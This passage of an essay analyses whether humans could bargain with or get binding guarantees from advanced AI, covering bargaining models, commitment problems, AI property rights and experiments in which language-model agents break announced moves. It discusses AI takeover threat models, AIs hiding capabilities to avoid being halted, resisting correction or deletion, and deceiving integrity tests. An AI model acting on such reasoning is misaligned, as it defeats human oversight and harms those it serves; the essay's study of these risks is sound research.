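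Mohseni calls the assumption that an AI will always want more resources the "premise of insatiable goals". Technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more. The premise seems plausible for an AI that wants as much of something as possible, but much less plausible for one whose goals are easy to satisfy. When Mohseni reran the model with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability, the typical required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51 among cases where the AI was highly independent and powerful and humans had a lot to lose.

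Training might also teach an AI to value a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, instead of welfare itself. If only half of the stand-in's value tracks how people really fare, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.94 behaves in the bargain like one with 0.89, which isn't enough at κ = 100.

### Competing suppliers and control of chips

The analysis so far treats humans as a single bargaining party, which they almost never are. Suppose two countries can each make the chips an AI depends on. The chips are worth 50 units to the AI, and each country gets 4 if it sells nothing. If one country holds out for 30, the other can offer the same chips for 29. The first then offers 28, and they keep undercutting each other until the seller gets only 4. Neither country ends up better off than if it had sold nothing, even if the AI depends completely on the chips.

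Dependence therefore helps only a supplier that nobody can undercut, such as a country with the only factories, or a group of countries that sells jointly and keeps to its agreement. Ordinary workers can be undercut, because there are billions of them and most can replace one another.

Competition among AIs raises the human share, but only up to the fraction of their productivity that the AIs would lose without human help. If several AIs bid for that help and each could keep 95% of its productivity without it, none will offer more than 5% of the resources. With s = 10, that would leave humans well short of the tenth they need. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, might not bid against each other at all.

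Some people want to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres, but that would preserve leverage only for whoever held the controls. In Mohseni's example, with s = 10 and κ = 100, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite needs no alignment from the AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95% already need an alignment of 0.81 when the AI's independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9.

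The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more if talks failed. If the majority had the elite's figures for both, it would need no alignment at half independence. Competition among workers is a good reason to expect them to have less bargaining power, but laws and elections could partly make up for it.

The majority would also have to bargain with the elite, and the same reasoning applies. If the promisor is a group of people with obedient AI, θ is their independence from everyone else. A government whose machines do the work and the fighting needs few workers, soldiers or taxpayers. States that depend little on taxing their citizens already tend to be less accountable to them.

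### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people will always have work to sell, though it wouldn't stop an AI from seizing what they own. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs because the supply of AI is limited. But he allows that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI.

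In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that θ is less than 1, because people add something to what AI can produce. But their contribution has to be worth more than the share they need, and comparative advantage doesn't ensure that. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns for it.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if AI could do all valuable work. Suppose the computing needed to do a bookkeeper's work for a day could otherwise produce $3 worth of something else. Nobody would pay the bookkeeper more than $3 a day. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because computing is scarce and the bookkeeper saves some of it, but the wage stops growing with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that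 all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before. Suppose a small but representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people do now. They would produce output worth their old wages there. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add the most, so they must add at least as much outside the zone, and their wages must be at least as high. If talks with AI fail, humans can use such a zone to go back to how they lived before, so the disagreement point is as good as the baseline and δ is 0.

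This works if computing and human skill are the only scarce things. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, and the argument about wages fails, as Restrepo acknowledges. He replies that people own the land, so they would gain more in rent than they lost in wages. That's true as long as they keep owning the land, but their continued ownership is what they wanted the guarantee to protect.

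Even Matthew Barnett, a founder of the company Mechanize and an enthusiast for automation, doesn't rely on comparative advantage. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he puts the chance that human wages fall below what people need to live at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. His main long-run reason is that some inputs, such as land, can't grow. Suppose output is

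Y = A·L^0.6·K^0.3·W^0.1

where A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI workers, K is capital and W is land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, output grows only about 500-fold, so each worker's wage falls by half unless technology doubles what everyone can produce. Barnett thinks technology could keep ahead for many years, but it has physical limits. Human workers used to set a floor, because wages below subsistence would eventually reduce their number. AI workers that need less energy than people would remove it.

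In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett and two colleagues expect people to live very well on investments, rents and pensions while trillions of machines do the work. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can draw pensions of more than $5,700 a month. But superintelligent machines, unlike Qatar's migrants, could perhaps overpower the state that pays the pensions. People can receive income from property or welfare even if AI doesn't need them, but once they have no bargaining power, someone has to enforce their claim to it.

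### Whether AI would leave people alone

An AI that doesn't need humans may also have no reason to harm them. Barnett argues that as people control less of the world, they become easier to remove, but there is also less to gain by removing them. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today.

Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, humans lose nothing when talks fail, so δ is 0 and they keep their baseline, though they no longer gain from the relationship. But δ is above 0 if the AI wants the same resources as humans, even if it isn't hostile, and an AI with an insatiable goal wants all of them.

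The history of hunter-gatherers also fits Mohseni's position better than Barnett's. Farmers and herders took most of the land hunter-gatherers once lived on, largely because it was good, and many of the remaining groups live in deserts or deep forest. An AI spreading into space might leave Earth alone for similar reasons once it had better places to build, but it would build its first factories on Earth.

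People may want more than resources. They may also want to be able to correct the AI if it goes wrong, which gives it a reason to resist them even if its goals are modest. Mohseni finds that in this case the AI needs some alignment however little land and energy people ask for. Let c be the weight people put on control, ρ the chance that full control would lead them to correct the AI, and g the value the AI places on its current goal. If the AI can dictate terms, and if no amount of consumption would make up for losing control entirely, it needs

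α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

With c = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and g = 0.8, the requirement is 0.67. It doesn't grow with capability, but it does grow with ρ, so an AI has to care more to accept oversight that works well. A guarantee that covers only resources avoids this conflict and would be easier for an AI to accept, but it would leave humans with no say in anything outside their share.

### Barnett's case for a settlement

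Barnett expects that powerful AIs would usually make a deal with humans rather than go to war, even if their goals were very different from ours. The general reasoning, given in a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, is that rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate should prefer trade to war, whatever they value, because war uses up more resources and is riskier. Political scientists who take this view attribute war to bargaining failures: one side misjudges the other's strength, neither can trust the other to keep the terms, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. Barnett doubts that these problems would be serious between humans and AI.

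Land and energy are easy to divide, but information about the AI's capabilities is more of a problem. If humans would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable, such an AI gains by appearing weaker than it is. Mohseni shows that this holds whether or not the AI is aligned. If the AI gains 10 from being allowed to continue and loses 1 by hiding its abilities, tests would have to catch it at least nine times in ten to make honesty worthwhile. As long as highly capable AIs aren't too common, humans will let an apparently weak AI continue, and so may be negotiating with a party whose strength they badly underestimate. An AI could avoid this by demonstrating what it can do, but only if it no longer expected to be halted.

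Even if Barnett is right that there would be no war, the terms might be very poor. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI, describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but would prefer not to risk it. The AI offers humans 0.1% of the reachable universe and keeps the rest. If its chance of winning is 99.9% and a war would destroy nothing, 0.1% is also the most it would offer. At a 99.9999% chance of winning, the most it would offer is a millionth. Both sides can gain from a deal only because people would much rather have a thousandth for certain than a one-in-a-thousand chance of everything.

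A thousandth of the reachable universe would still be about 15 million galaxies, based on Toby Ord's figures for how many galaxies each year of delay would put out of reach. But when the agreement is signed, the AI would have only the Earth to divide, and a thousandth of the land would be far too little for everyone alive. A patient AI could give humans a much larger share at first, because it would lose so little by waiting, but an AI in a race with others might not be able to.

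So a patient AI with a small fear of losing might well offer terms that most people would gladly accept. But it would have to hand over nearly all of the promised galaxies after it no longer feared losing. Mohseni finds that humans who expect a stronger AI to reopen the deal may prefer to halt its development, even when both sides would have gained from continuing.

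## Whether an AI can bind the stronger AI it becomes

An AI that has its own goals but is still weak enough for humans to stop might offer them a share of future resources if they let it grow. It would then have to keep that promise after becoming far more capable.

The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) described how this commitment problem can lead to war between states when one side is getting stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a country close to a decisive strategic advantage might reassure its rivals, calls Powell's work a canonical example. In Powell's work, bargaining collapses even though both sides have complete information.

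### Why humans might refuse a deal that would benefit them

Suppose humans and an AI divide the world's resources over two periods, and the resources are worth 1 in each period. Humans are stronger in the first period, and the AI will be dominant in the second. If humans attack now, they have a 70% chance of winning. The winner holds everything in both periods, and each side loses 0.2 from the fighting. On average, humans get 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the AI gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4.

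If humans wait, they get at most 1, because even if the AI lets them have everything in the first period, they'll have nothing in the second. So they do better by attacking, although a promise that the AI kept would be better for both sides than war.

| What happens | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack now | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Humans wait, and the AI later takes everything | 1 | 1 |
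| Humans wait, and the AI keeps a promise to leave them 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Humans would rather attack than accept a promise below 0.2, and the AI would rather fight than make one above 0.6, so any promise in between would work for both. But in the second period, the AI gains 0.3 by breaking its promise and loses nothing. Humans can foresee this, so they attack, even though the AI may have made the offer in good faith and would have welcomed a way to bind itself.

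Humans don't need to stay as strong as they were. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting in the second period. If humans still had a 30% chance of winning that fight, they could expect 0.2 from it, so the AI would have to leave them at least that much, and they'd have no reason to attack early. Attacking early becomes attractive when their chance of winning the later fight falls below 30%.

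In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects AI to cause unusually large and sudden shifts of this kind, because capabilities grow with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI will increasingly help to improve AI. He compares the resulting danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could build a bomb. The rising side may also foresee such an attack and strike first.

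Goldstein notes, drawing on Fearon's later work, that gradual shifts are less likely to cause war because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. But the human share could still shrink a little every year.

Some bargains also shift power. Two states can hardly compromise over high ground such as the Golan Heights, because whoever holds it will be stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein thinks humans and AI would face the same difficulty in bargaining over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may switch it off. A guarantee over resources raises a milder version of the problem, because everything humans give the AI in return for its promise makes it better able to break that promise.

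His analysis covers AI with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger AI because he thinks models of strategic conflict no longer apply to it, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. He therefore explains why humans might fight while they still can, but says little about what they would receive afterwards.

Today's language models can also argue for acting before the balance of power shifts. They did so in every game about a power transition in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulated nuclear crises. In at least one scenario, however, the model had been told that the opportunity might not come again, so it didn't arrive at this reasoning entirely on its own.

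In Mohseni's model, humans can halt AI development instead of attacking. Suppose halting would keep output at 10 units a year, split equally, and continuing would raise it to 100. Any later split that gave each side more than 5 would be better for both. If humans expect the AI to leave them only 1, they halt, and the world loses 90 units a year. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself in advance to a later split, humans would halt only when no split could make both sides better off.

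The terms would still depend on when the two sides made the deal. If they split the 90 extra units equally while humans can still halt the transition, humans get 50. If the AI already has nine tenths of the bargaining power, humans get 14. Once humans can no longer halt the transition, they have nothing left to trade and get the 1 unit the AI chooses to leave. Mohseni therefore recommends building devices that commit AI to future terms while humans can still stop the transition, though he concedes that such a device would have to bind an AI that might later become smart enough to get around it.

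Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make binding promises could also make extortion and brinkmanship easier. In the two-period example, an AI that could bind itself first might commit to handing over only 0.21. Humans would then have to accept 0.21 or fight for slightly less.

### Why the stronger AI might not keep its word

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans shouldn't make such deals at all. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what humans want but that humans can still shut down. It offers them a large fraction of the universe in exchange for being allowed to grow.

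People often keep promises that no longer benefit them, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would happen to give an AI the same habit. The usual explanation for the human habit is that a reputation for honesty benefits people over many dealings, but too slowly and indirectly for natural selection to pick out the cases where it matters. A general distaste for cheating evolved more easily. An AI could instead learn when a good reputation is useful, and keep its promises only in those cases.

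Even training on examples of kept deals might not help. They think it could leave a superintelligence with some strange preference that barely resembles promise-keeping, just as selection for reproductive success left humans with a love of ice cream.

Human honour is also unreliable between unequal parties. Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company backed the commander Mir Jafar's bid to rule Bengal but soon became its effective ruler. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers generously rewarded even their foreign supporters. Those rulers' behaviour suggests that honour can survive a large change in power, but it gives no reason to expect honour in a mind that didn't evolve among people.

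An AI without honour would need a practical reason to keep its word. Two parties who will deal with each other again usually have one, because each can punish the other for cheating. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player gains by cheating in the tenth, when no round remains for punishment. A dominant AI would always be in that position with humans, because they could never punish it, but it might still have a reason to keep its word if it feared that it was in a simulation and might lose a reward for cheating.

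Yudkowsky and Soares's third point is the hardest to answer. Suppose a lab has an AI that truly wants a deal, because a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. Even if the AI could bind its future self, humans couldn't distinguish it from an AI that was lying or mistaken about what it would later do.

They compare the lab to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so the buyer should accept only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. Knowing that 90% of the cars in the yard work isn't enough, because the salesman chooses which one to bring out. If he sees that the buyer can't tell the difference, he'll bring a broken one. Similarly, an AI might keep its promises only to those who could have caught it lying.

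The AI could offer humans tools for inspecting its thinking, or help them build safeguards. But an AI that can design good ones could probably also plant a weakness in them.

Humans might still be tempted to gamble. Suppose they think there's an even chance that the AI will hand over half the universe, and they release it because an expected quarter of the universe is more than the rival's AI would leave them. They would have been just as willing to release an AI that would break its promise. The AI will later see that its release didn't depend on whether it would keep its promise, so it has no reason to hand anything over. The promise matters only if humans can recognise an AI that would break it and would actually refuse to release that AI.

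Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs may well keep deals, especially after being trained to talk like honourable people. But they think of the later superintelligence as a different person, and point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. The comparison is imperfect because four-year-olds can't determine what kind of adult they become, while an AI might be able to rewrite its later self.

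### FairBot and the need for readable minds

The standard model of this kind of mistrust is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two criminals in separate cells and invite each to inform on the other. The table shows how many years each would serve.

| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 1 |
| **A informs** | A 1, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

Whatever B does, A serves one year less by informing, and the same is true for B. So both inform and serve three years, although they'd have served only two if both had stayed silent.

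In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute showed how computer programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Their program FairBot cooperates (stays silent) if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its proofs are sound, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, neither seems able to decide until the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

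1. If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
2. Each program can prove step 1 by reading the code of both.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
4. So each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are written in different languages. The same researchers designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but takes advantage of some that would cooperate regardless. Humans who released an AI on its word alone would be in the same position as the programs PrudentBot takes advantage of.

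A superintelligence could presumably understand humans well enough for this method to work, but the method fails because humans couldn't understand the AI equally well. They would have to work out from billions of numbers that no person wrote how the AI would make decisions after it had become much more intelligent. Developers can sometimes tell from a current model's written reasoning or internal activity that it is planning to deceive them, but they can't reliably establish what it intends. Two superintelligences might be able to read each other, or to build a third that both trusted, but that would only help them keep promises to each other.

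Anyone who understood minds well enough to ensure that an AI would keep its promise might also be able to build one that wanted to leave humans a share anyway. So a promise is worth pursuing only if an AI that keeps its word is much easier to build or recognise than one that shares human values.

### The plan to find an honourable AI

*Honorable AI*, an online essay signed "Kaarel", argues that it is much easier. Developers would look for an AI that is about as intelligent as a very capable person, can improve itself quickly, and would keep its promises even in extreme situations. They would offer it half the universe. In return, it would prevent anyone from building AGI for a thousand years, disturb human life as little as possible, and then leave with its own kind for its half. If it refused, it could carry on living for a while, but the developers would eventually pause its world.

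Under this plan, humans judge a mind at roughly their own level and rely on it to preserve its promise as it grows, so they don't have to work out how a superintelligence thinks. Kaarel expects preserving the promise to be far easier for the AI than designing a new, friendly mind would be for humans, because the AI would only have to change itself carefully.

The AI must never lie, and it must be able to change itself so that it will do what it has decided to do. It would rather have half the universe than nothing, but it can't say yes to the offer unless it means it. So it turns itself into an AI that will keep the bargain, and then truthfully says yes.

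Dishonest AIs would say yes too, so the developers learn nothing from the answer alone. They have to judge the AI's character before they make the offer. The promise still matters, because most honourable AIs would have no particular wish to give humans half of anything unless they had promised to.

Kaarel estimates how common such minds are by imagining evolution on many planets. Perhaps one planet in a hundred would produce intelligent creatures at least as trustworthy towards strangers as humans are. Perhaps at least a hundred people alive today, or about one in a hundred million, would keep such a promise to aliens. Multiplying the two fractions implies that at least one creature in ten billion would keep it. A commenter suggests between one in a thousand and one in ten million, because members of many species might read each other's minds better than humans can, which would make honesty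 more advantageous.

These numbers are guesses based on one species, and Kaarel's own remarks in the discussion weaken them. Kaarel says there might be fewer than a hundred suitable people, and wasn't more than 90% sure that any particular person would make the promise and keep it. Kaarel also wouldn't currently feel able to make it, except perhaps after ten years of preparation.

The estimates are also for creatures that evolved in societies. Kaarel accepts that honourable minds could be far rarer among AIs that learned by practising subjects such as mathematics and engineering. Language models learn from human writing, which might make them more likely to be honourable or only better at sounding honourable.

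If honourable minds are rare, the developers need an extremely good test. Suppose the test never rejects an honourable mind. The table shows the chance that a mind that passes is honourable, depending on how many dishonourable minds also pass.

| Honourable minds | 1 in 1,000 dishonourable minds passes | 1 in a million passes | 1 in 10 billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
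| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 50% |

An excellent test would be enough under the commenter's most optimistic estimate, but at Kaarel's lower bound, a test that wrongly passed only one cheat in a million would still pass ten thousand cheats for every honourable mind.

Kaarel would look at an AI's record of keeping promises and at what it writes privately about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. In that thought experiment, a man is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will rescue him only if he'll pay once they reach town, when he will no longer need the driver. Kaarel would want an AI that had thought carefully about such cases and concluded that the man should pay. Ideally, the AI would also have decided in its ordinary life, for instance in a diary, to be honest from then on.

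Another participant is sceptical of what people say about themselves in essays, but thinks AIs might be easier to check. Developers could put thousands of copies of an AI into strange situations, none remembering the others' trials, and see whether it acted as it had said it would in its essays.

All of this depends on the AI not knowing what the developers are looking for. A dishonourable AI that knew would have good reason to write the right essays and pass the trials. Kaarel would therefore prefer to search simulated societies that know nothing of our world, and to discard any that guess. But this would probably make the AIs less capable and harder to understand. Companies also build AI very differently today, training models on text that discusses how people test them. Kaarel expects that training an AI directly on tests of integrity would mostly produce AIs that only appear honourable.

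TsviBT, who debated the plan with Kaarel, suspects that the kind of honesty humans have comes naturally only to minds as limited as ours. On this view, a more capable mind would do better to be honest with those who can detect its lies and deceive everyone else. It might sincerely tell its equals that it is honourable and still not act honourably towards humans.

TsviBT also thinks it can be right to break a promise. If aliens who ate babies had extracted a promise from a person, that person should probably break it. An AI might similarly come to think it should break its promise to humans because of what they were doing with their half of the universe.

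Kaarel replies that an AI could become less honest in new dealings without dropping its old commitments, and that it might not have to grow much to do what humans asked. A mind at the level of the best humans, running a hundred times faster and able to copy itself, might get AI banned within about a year. That seems a reasonable answer for the ban, but it's less convincing for the resources, because humans would need their half for billions of years and the AI would hardly stay near human level all that time. Kaarel hopes the two halves could be separated completely enough that neither side could interfere with the other, but isn't sure this is possible.

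The circumstances of the offer could also undermine it. Refusing would mean something close to death for the AI, and even an honourable mind might feel free to lie under that pressure. Developers who sought better terms by inviting bids from several AIs would favour dishonest ones, which can promise anything because they don't intend to keep their promises.

Kaarel calls this only a "proto-plan" and thinks it might take a careful civilisation centuries. No version of it looks quick enough to finish before somebody else builds AGI. It does show a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a mind could keep a promise without fearing punishment, and humans might in principle learn to recognise such a mind. But they would have to do so almost without error, while AIs with every reason to imitate such a mind tried to pass as one.

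### How often today's AI agents keep their promises

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents built on language models do what they say they'll do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games in which each player publicly announces a move and then privately chooses one.

In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish is worth $5 to a diner and costs $2, and the expensive dish is worth $10 and costs $8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead, compared with $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 in value and pays only $1.20 of the extra $6, so each diner is tempted to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one.

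Across all the games, the models departed from their announced moves 56.6% of the time. The rate ranged from 29.4% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they would gain at the group's expense.

It's doubtful that these were broken promises. The experimenters had assigned the announcements and told each model to maximise its payout, which makes going back on them more like bluffing at poker, and that isn't dishonourable. Most models' written reasoning showed little sign that they had noticed they were going back on anything, although they may have noticed without writing it down.

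In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents choose their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the six games in groups of five for ten rounds, making about 126,000 decisions. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted.

The same model could keep most of its announcements in one game and break most of them in another. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but broke 61.9% in a game where someone has to volunteer to accept a loss. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the effort game and 96.7% in the restaurant game. Llama had the highest rate, 98.6%, in a game where players decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded.

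In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private written plan. This suggests deliberate deception, though a written plan may not show how a model reached its decision. A high breach rate also doesn't always mean that anyone lost out. In the restaurant game, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off.

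In the restaurant, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, before it had seen any results, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Shi and colleagues think it may have learned that deception didn't help it, or may have been reacting to the wording of the prompt. If it did learn from the results, its later honesty is poor evidence that a dominant AI would keep a guarantee, because that AI would face no further rounds in which honesty benefited it.

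*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports more favourable results. Messages from agents with neutral or benevolent roles did help partners predict the senders' next moves. After both sides had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time when they could exchange messages and 9% when they couldn't.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) found that AI agents sometimes followed through on what they said and sometimes did not. In one exchange, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both agents then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated.

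An agent can also fail to keep a promise without intending to deceive. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether agents make promises they have no means of keeping. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) looks at office assistants in simulated group chats. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even if that person had no right to release them. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. A clear rule about who may release a promise corrected the larger models' mistake. A guarantee would need such a rule too, because it would be of little use if the AI dropped its promise to humanity when one official told it to.

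These experiments provide little evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The models were playing for small or imaginary stakes, often under instructions to win, and they were no more capable when they had to keep their promises than when they made them. The results are still evidence against assuming that an AI trained on human writing will reliably keep its word. A closer test would have a model make a promise, train it until it was much more capable, and then check whether it kept the promise when it could gain by breaking it, though that model would still be far less powerful than an AI that could take everything.

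### Deals with AIs that are still weak

The experiments bear more directly on deals that don't have to outlast human power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over but could help to stop more dangerous ones built later. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a deal in which an AI would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay it afterwards if they verified that it had complied. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument for such offers, which is that an AI with no cooperative options is left with only uncooperative ones.

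In these deals, unlike in a guarantee, the AI does its part first, while humans can still check its work and punish it, so the harder question is whether the AI can trust humans to pay. The deals are therefore more practical than a promise from a future superintelligence, but they reserve nothing for humans once a stronger AI arrives. At most, humans could use them to buy a weak AI's help in building something that would enforce a guarantee later, and they would need a way to check that the weak AI had built it honestly.

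## Whether property law would protect human owners

Humans already own nearly all the world's land, companies and power plants. If AIs with goals of their own obeyed existing property law, people could live on rent and dividends after their work lost its value, and nobody would have to judge whether each AI was honourable. Robin Hanson thinks this could work if the same law covers AIs and humans. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that gains from trade would give AIs a reason to respect human property, while Guive Assadi argues that each AI would respect it for fear of losing its own.

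### Hanson's retirement abroad

In a 2009 blog post excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. He thinks humans could likewise live comfortably on "retirement income" in a rich robot society, even if they were not central to it.

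But Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law to keep the peace with us as they use among themselves.

Hanson describes a good outcome, but his comparison gives little reason to expect that AIs would choose it. A country that robbed its foreign pensioners would soon stop attracting new ones, and their home governments might retaliate. AIs would have no further humans to attract, and humans would have no government strong enough to protect them.

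### Salib and Goldstein's case for trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), start from the fact that AI systems are now the property of the companies that make them. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. The article represents the situation with these payoffs:

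| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Permanently shutting down an AI counts as an attack, and so does an AI seizing power. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000.

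Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion can't be made worse off. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans can gain 5,000 from a one-sided attack that forces an AI to work for them, but the law makes them leave the AI 1,500, so they keep 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and humans would rather use the AI than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if the attack were worth only 3,999, no split would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. Humans would also always gain by revoking the right.

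Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach no court would be left to hear the case. But an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking.

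The model leaves out impatience. Enough impatience would make any number of trades insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein think it would only increase the number needed. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before it, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded every day would therefore have to value next year at least about 80% as much as this year, and one that traded once a year would have to value it more than 99.94% as much.

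The trading must also have no foreseeable end. Suppose an AI expects that after 1,000 more trades it will no longer need people. If it expects a total payoff of 3,000 from those trades and 5,000 from attacking, it attacks. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack even earlier. Even if trade could go on forever, both sides would attack if each expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would signal that humans want peace.

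The article argues only that rights would restrain AIs of roughly human ability, though it says this range could be very wide in both directions. For example, an AI short of chips rather than energy might pay people to maintain its servers, because their labor wouldn't use up its chips. Much stronger AIs "may simply not need anything from humans", and if those came first, it would make no difference whether they had rights.

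To keep AIs within this range, Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets. These limits seem sensible, but they would be hard to enforce against an AI that owned data centres and could hire other AIs.

This argument gives little reason to think that people who live on what they own would be protected. An AI might buy their land and metals because it would lose more by fighting for them, but only until it had what it wanted. After that, as the article acknowledges, the safety benefits depend on human labour still being valuable. Mohseni likewise objects that property rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from taking.

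Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each side still had something to offer and could hurt the other.

### Assadi's case for sparing idle owners

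In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at Barnett's company Mechanize, doesn't assume that AIs will want human labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war over it. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

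He argues that if AIs owned property under the same law as people, they would have the same reason not to rob humans. It wouldn't matter that humans did no useful work, just as it doesn't matter how hard a particular Alaskan works.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, interviewer Daniel Filan objects that Alaskans are in much the same position as other Americans, whereas humans who did no work would be in a very different position from AIs that did all of it. In response, Assadi imagines three classes of AI: weak (A), medium (B) and strong (C). If the B and C AIs take humans' property because humans are no longer useful, the A AIs will worry. Filan replies that the A AIs are still doing useful work, so the stronger ones have a reason to keep them. Assadi says newer AIs will eventually make the A AIs obsolete too, and they will then live on their savings like the humans. A rule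 that those who don't work lose everything is therefore bad for anyone who expects to stop working.

This requires AI to keep improving after humans have become useless, and old AIs to fall behind rather than receive upgrades. Assadi suggests that changing fashions could make AIs obsolete even if technology stopped advancing, and that if AIs can be upgraded, perhaps humans can too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, because designers can make them upgradable, whereas brains didn't evolve to be upgraded.

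Filan also asks about a case in which AIs that will never become obsolete do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the other 40%. The strongest AIs don't fear for their own property, but Assadi points out that they still need the weaker ones, which might strike or demand higher wages.

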